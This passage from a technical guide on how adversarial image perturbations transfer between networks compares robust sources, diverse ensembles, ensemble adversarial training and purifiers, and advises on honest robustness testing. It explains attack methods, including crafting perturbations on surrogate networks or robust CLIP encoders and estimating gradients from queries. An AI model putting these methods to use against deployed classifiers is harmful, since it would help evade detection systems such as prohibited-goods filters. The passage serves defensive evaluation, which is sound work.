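A length of 0.1 is tiny compared with the attack's perturbations, which can be about 240 times as long, but training against such small changes still makes the source rely less on the most fragile patterns in the images. An ordinary source relies on many of these patterns, and the target may rely on different ones, so an attack can fool the source by reversing patterns that the target doesn't use. To fool a slightly robust source, the attack has to change sturdier patterns, which Springer and colleagues argue that all ordinary networks also use. A source that is too robust doesn't use many of the patterns that ordinary targets rely on, so the attack leaves them unchanged. This would explain why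 transfer to the convolutional networks fell again at a length of 1.

The researchers also tried to make the source's internal features resemble those of a different image. With slightly robust sources, the target's features changed in a similar way, but with ordinary sources they mostly didn't. This supports their explanation, although every source was a ResNet-50. Adversarial training also tends to make the loss flatter, so flatness may account for part of the benefit, but probably not all of it, because attacks from sources trained only for flatness transferred much less well to Inception v3 and ViT-B.

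Springer and colleagues found that attacks on adversarially trained targets succeeded more often as the source became more robust. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, made a similar comparison with many more architectures. They trained 36 architectures and tested transfer from four small ones to eight larger ones, using an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each. Their attack combined momentum with gradients averaged over darkened copies of the image. The table gives the targets' average accuracy under attack, so lower figures mean stronger transfer.

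| Source | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Attacks made on adversarially trained sources transferred better to both kinds of target, especially to adversarially trained ones. However, Awad and colleagues trained these networks to withstand changes of only 2/255 and attacked them with changes of 16/255. Direct PGD with a budget of just 5/255 reduced their accuracy to between 3% and 13%. The 13.2% in the table therefore shows shared weaknesses only among mildly robust networks. It also counts errors on clean images, and the adversarially trained networks classified only 50% to 72% of those correctly.

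### Testing a network honestly

A developer who tests a network against attacks from a single source learns mainly how well it resists attacks from that source. A test report should state whether each source shares the target's architecture, training data, training procedure, random starting weights or pretrained weights. "ResNet-50 to ResNet-50" could describe two networks trained from scratch or two fine-tuned from the same public weights, and the second pair will usually share more weaknesses. Reporting size is also useful because Gubri found that, in five families of architectures, transfer was highest between networks of similar size.

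If the target started from public pretrained weights, the test's source networks should include the original public network and a copy fine-tuned in the same way as the target. The test should also include a slightly robust source and an attack that combines several independently trained networks. Leaving these out makes the target look safer than it is, because an attacker can still use them.

The perturbation budget can greatly change an attack's success rate. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* recommends 4/255 for untargeted attacks, because larger changes may cause errors just by degrading the image. The best attack from an ordinary ResNet-50 succeeded on 71.9% of images at 16/255 but only 14.3% at 4/255. A small budget is better for studying what networks have in common, but a real attacker may not keep to it. A security test should therefore cover every budget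 an attacker could plausibly use, with random noise of the same size for comparison.

The report should also give the worst case beside the average. Suppose each of three sources fools the target on 20% of images. If they all succeed on the same images, an attacker with all three can fool the target on 20%, but if they succeed on entirely different images, the figure is 60%. The average is 20% in both cases. With the deepfake detectors, the average source had a success rate of 7.2%, while choosing the best source for each image gave 91.9%. A measured rate of zero should also have a margin of error, because no successes in 500 independent trials is consistent with a true rate of about 0.6%.

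### Hiding the weights or changing the seed

Keeping the weights secret prevents an attacker from computing the target's gradient directly. If the weights leak, the developer can retrain the network from a new seed. Perturbations computed on the old weights then lose the part of their effect that was specific to the old training run, although any effect common to both runs remains.

Gubri's experiments suggest that a secret new seed gives little protection when the attacker knows the architecture and has similar data. Adversarial images crafted on one ResNet-50 fooled another, independently trained one in 57.8% of cases, and crafting them on five together raised this to 92.8%. The attacker can therefore recover most of the lost success by training for 650 epochs instead of 130, or for 225 with the cyclical method. Secrecy protects even less when the target has a frozen public backbone, because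 the attacker can download the backbone and retraining the head from a new seed doesn't change how sensitive the features are to each pixel.

Some systems pick one of several networks at random for each image, so that the attacker can't know which one will process it. This doesn't help if the networks share weaknesses. If a perturbation fools each network 60% of the time, it will still succeed 60% of the time when the network is chosen at random.

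### Ensembles trained to differ

A developer can also combine several networks and train them to have different weaknesses. Wiedeman and Wang's decorrelation loss does this by making the networks' features less similar. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) targets the non-robust features more directly. Suppose one training image shows a dog and another a cat. The method slightly perturbs the dog image until one network's internal features for it resemble those for the cat image. It then trains the other networks to label the perturbed image "dog", so they learn not to rely on the patterns that misled the first. All the networks take turns in both roles.

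Yang and colleagues' method reduced transfer between ensemble members and made the ensemble harder to fool with perturbations from outside networks. But the ensemble remained vulnerable to direct attacks and to large transferred perturbations. They expected this because the method spreads out the vulnerabilities without removing them.

A linear example shows how much this can help. Suppose an ensemble averages the scores of k networks, each with a score of m for the correct label and a gradient of length 1. If the gradients are perpendicular, the average gradient has length 1/√k, so a direct attack on the whole ensemble needs a perturbation of length m√k. An attacker who has only one member needs a perturbation of length mk. With three members, these lengths are about 1.7 and 3 times the length needed against a single network. The ensemble would need 100 members to make the direct attack's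 perturbation ten times as long.

Even a modest alignment removes most of this benefit. If every pair of gradients has a cosine of c, the average gradient has length

√((1 + (k − 1)c) / k)

which never falls below √c. With c = 0.3, no number of members can make the direct attack more than 1.83 times as hard.

### Training on perturbations from other networks

A developer who expects transferred attacks can include them in the training set. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) added single-step perturbations computed on other networks that had already finished training. They did this because a network trained on its own single-step perturbations can learn a loss surface whose gradient at the clean image points in a direction that doesn't help an attacker. Single-step attacks on that network then fail, although many other perturbations still fool it. Training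 can't alter the gradients of the other, fixed networks, so the network has to learn to withstand their perturbations.

The resulting networks resisted the transferred attacks of the time well, and one won the first round of a 2017 competition on defences. Later attacks that transferred better considerably reduced the networks' accuracy, as Tramèr and colleagues acknowledged in a revised version of the paper.

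In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained a network against perturbations from a selection of public networks and tested it against 24 public networks and 11 attacks. On ImageNet, its accuracy was 62% under the strongest transferred attack, compared with 36% for the best adversarially trained network. Its clean accuracy was 78%, only two points below that of an undefended network. The added robustness is worth this small loss if attackers use only public sources. But the training doesn't prepare the network for a direct attack, and an attacker could build a private source unlike any in the test, for example by fine-tuning a copy of the defended network's own starting weights.

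### Adversarial training and shared sensitivity

Adversarial training computes perturbations on the network as it learns. It chooses weights that minimise

average of max over δ of L(x + δ, y)

where δ is any perturbation within the budget. In practice, a few attack steps approximate the maximum. Unlike training on other networks' perturbations, this directly targets the network's own weaknesses.

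In July 2026, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reported that defences trained or designed to be robust can end up sharing their remaining sensitivities. The study classified each pixel value as having a positive, negative or negligible effect on a network's loss, then compared the resulting maps between networks. Maps from ordinary networks had almost nothing in common, but those from adversarially trained networks were positively aligned, even across architectures, and concentrated on the objects in the images.

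With a budget of 4/255, direct PGD fooled four adversarially trained classifiers on 14% to 42% of images, while perturbations made on one of them fooled another on only 1.4% to 13.6%, or 5.8% on average. Each transfer rate was 10% to 32% of the success rate of a direct attack on the same target, so robust classifiers share a noticeable part of a small remaining weakness. These classifiers were much more robust than those of Awad and colleagues. Direct PGD with the same budget reduced the accuracy of the latter to between 6% and 19%.

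Attacks transfer much better between purifiers, which try to remove perturbations from an image before it reaches a classifier. Some purifiers blur or compress the image, and others use a diffusion model, which adds noise and then removes it. Perturbations computed through one fast diffusion purifier defeated eight other purifiers on 58% to 96% of images. However, every purifier passed its output to the same ResNet-50, whose weights the attack used. Sharing a classifier wasn't enough for high transfer, since perturbations computed through a blur filter succeeded on only 7% to 13% of images against four of the five diffusion purifiers. The study didn't test the attack when the classifier also differed.

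The same study compared three robust image encoders inside a system that answers questions about pictures. Perturbations transferred between them on 6% to 12% of images, or 43% to 91% of the success rate of direct attacks. This proportion is much higher than for the robust classifiers, but all three encoders are adversarially fine-tuned versions of CLIP, and the rest of the system was identical. Their shared weaknesses could therefore come from the pretrained starting weights as well as from similar training. The starting weights alone can't explain them, because perturbations from the original CLIP encoder almost never worked on its robust versions.

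### Why low transfer isn't robustness

A transfer rate depends on both the source's perturbations and the target's weaknesses. In the linear case, a defence that halves the alignment between source and target doubles the perturbation size needed for a transferred attack but doesn't change the size needed for a direct one.

Transferred attacks can succeed far less often than direct ones. In the July 2026 study, PGD perturbations from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on 5.6% of images, while direct PGD with the same budget fooled it on all of them. Nakkiran's perturbations, which were designed not to transfer, fooled their source network almost every time and new networks almost never.

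Attackers may also find ways to attack the target directly. The weights may leak, or the target may return probabilities, from which an attacker can estimate the gradient. For a direction v and a small distance h, the slope of the loss is approximately

(L(x + hv, y) − L(x − hv, y)) / 2h

which takes two queries. Measuring every pixel value of an ImageNet image separately would take about 300,000 queries, but an attacker can manage with far fewer by sampling random directions or starting from a transferred perturbation.

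If no perturbation within the budget fools the target, no perturbation transferred from another network can either. So when a transferred attack succeeds more often than a direct one with the same budget, it is a sign that the direct attack is missing perturbations that exist. The developer should then strengthen the direct attack before reporting its result.

### A worked choice for a fine-tuned public backbone

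Suppose a team at an online marketplace wants to detect photographs of prohibited goods, starting from a public backbone. It could freeze the backbone and train a new head, fine-tune all the weights, or fine-tune them all with adversarial training. Earlier experiments suggest that a classifier with a frozen backbone would inherit nearly all of the backbone's weaknesses, while full fine-tuning could remove many of them if the team has enough data.

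The team tests each version with a perturbation budget of 4/255 and counts only images that the version classifies correctly before the attack. The figures below are invented, but similar in pattern to the published results.

| Test | Frozen backbone | Full fine-tuning | Adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 94% | 96% | 90% |
| Fooled by an attack on the public backbone | 90% | 10% | 4% |
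| Fooled by a copy trained in the same way | 95% | 45% | 12% |
| Fooled by an ordinary network with another backbone | 4% | 4% | 2% |
| Fooled by a slightly robust network | 15% | 15% | 8% |
| Average of the four sources | 51% | 18.5% | 6.5% |
| Fooled by a direct attack | 100% | 100% | 35% |

If the team had tested with only the network that has a different backbone, all three versions would have looked safe. Testing with the copy trained in the same way rules out the frozen backbone, which is also less accurate on clean images than full fine-tuning.

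The choice between the other two depends on what share of images is manipulated and how harmful each error is. Under the worst transferred attack, full fine-tuning gets 47% of manipulated images wrong (1 − 0.96 × 0.55), and adversarial fine-tuning gets 21% wrong. On clean images, their error rates are 4% and 10%. If an error on a manipulated image is ten times as harmful as an ordinary one, adversarial fine-tuning does less harm overall once more than about 2.2% of images are manipulated. Using the average of the four sources instead of the worst raises this threshold to 9.2%.

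If the team expects sellers to manipulate 5% of their photographs, the average result favours ordinary fine-tuning, but the worst case favours adversarial fine-tuning. The team should use the worst case, because an attacker needs only the public backbone and some similar training images to build the most effective source. If the weights might leak, the direct attack is the relevant test, and adversarial fine-tuning becomes the better choice once sellers manipulate about 1% of their photographs.
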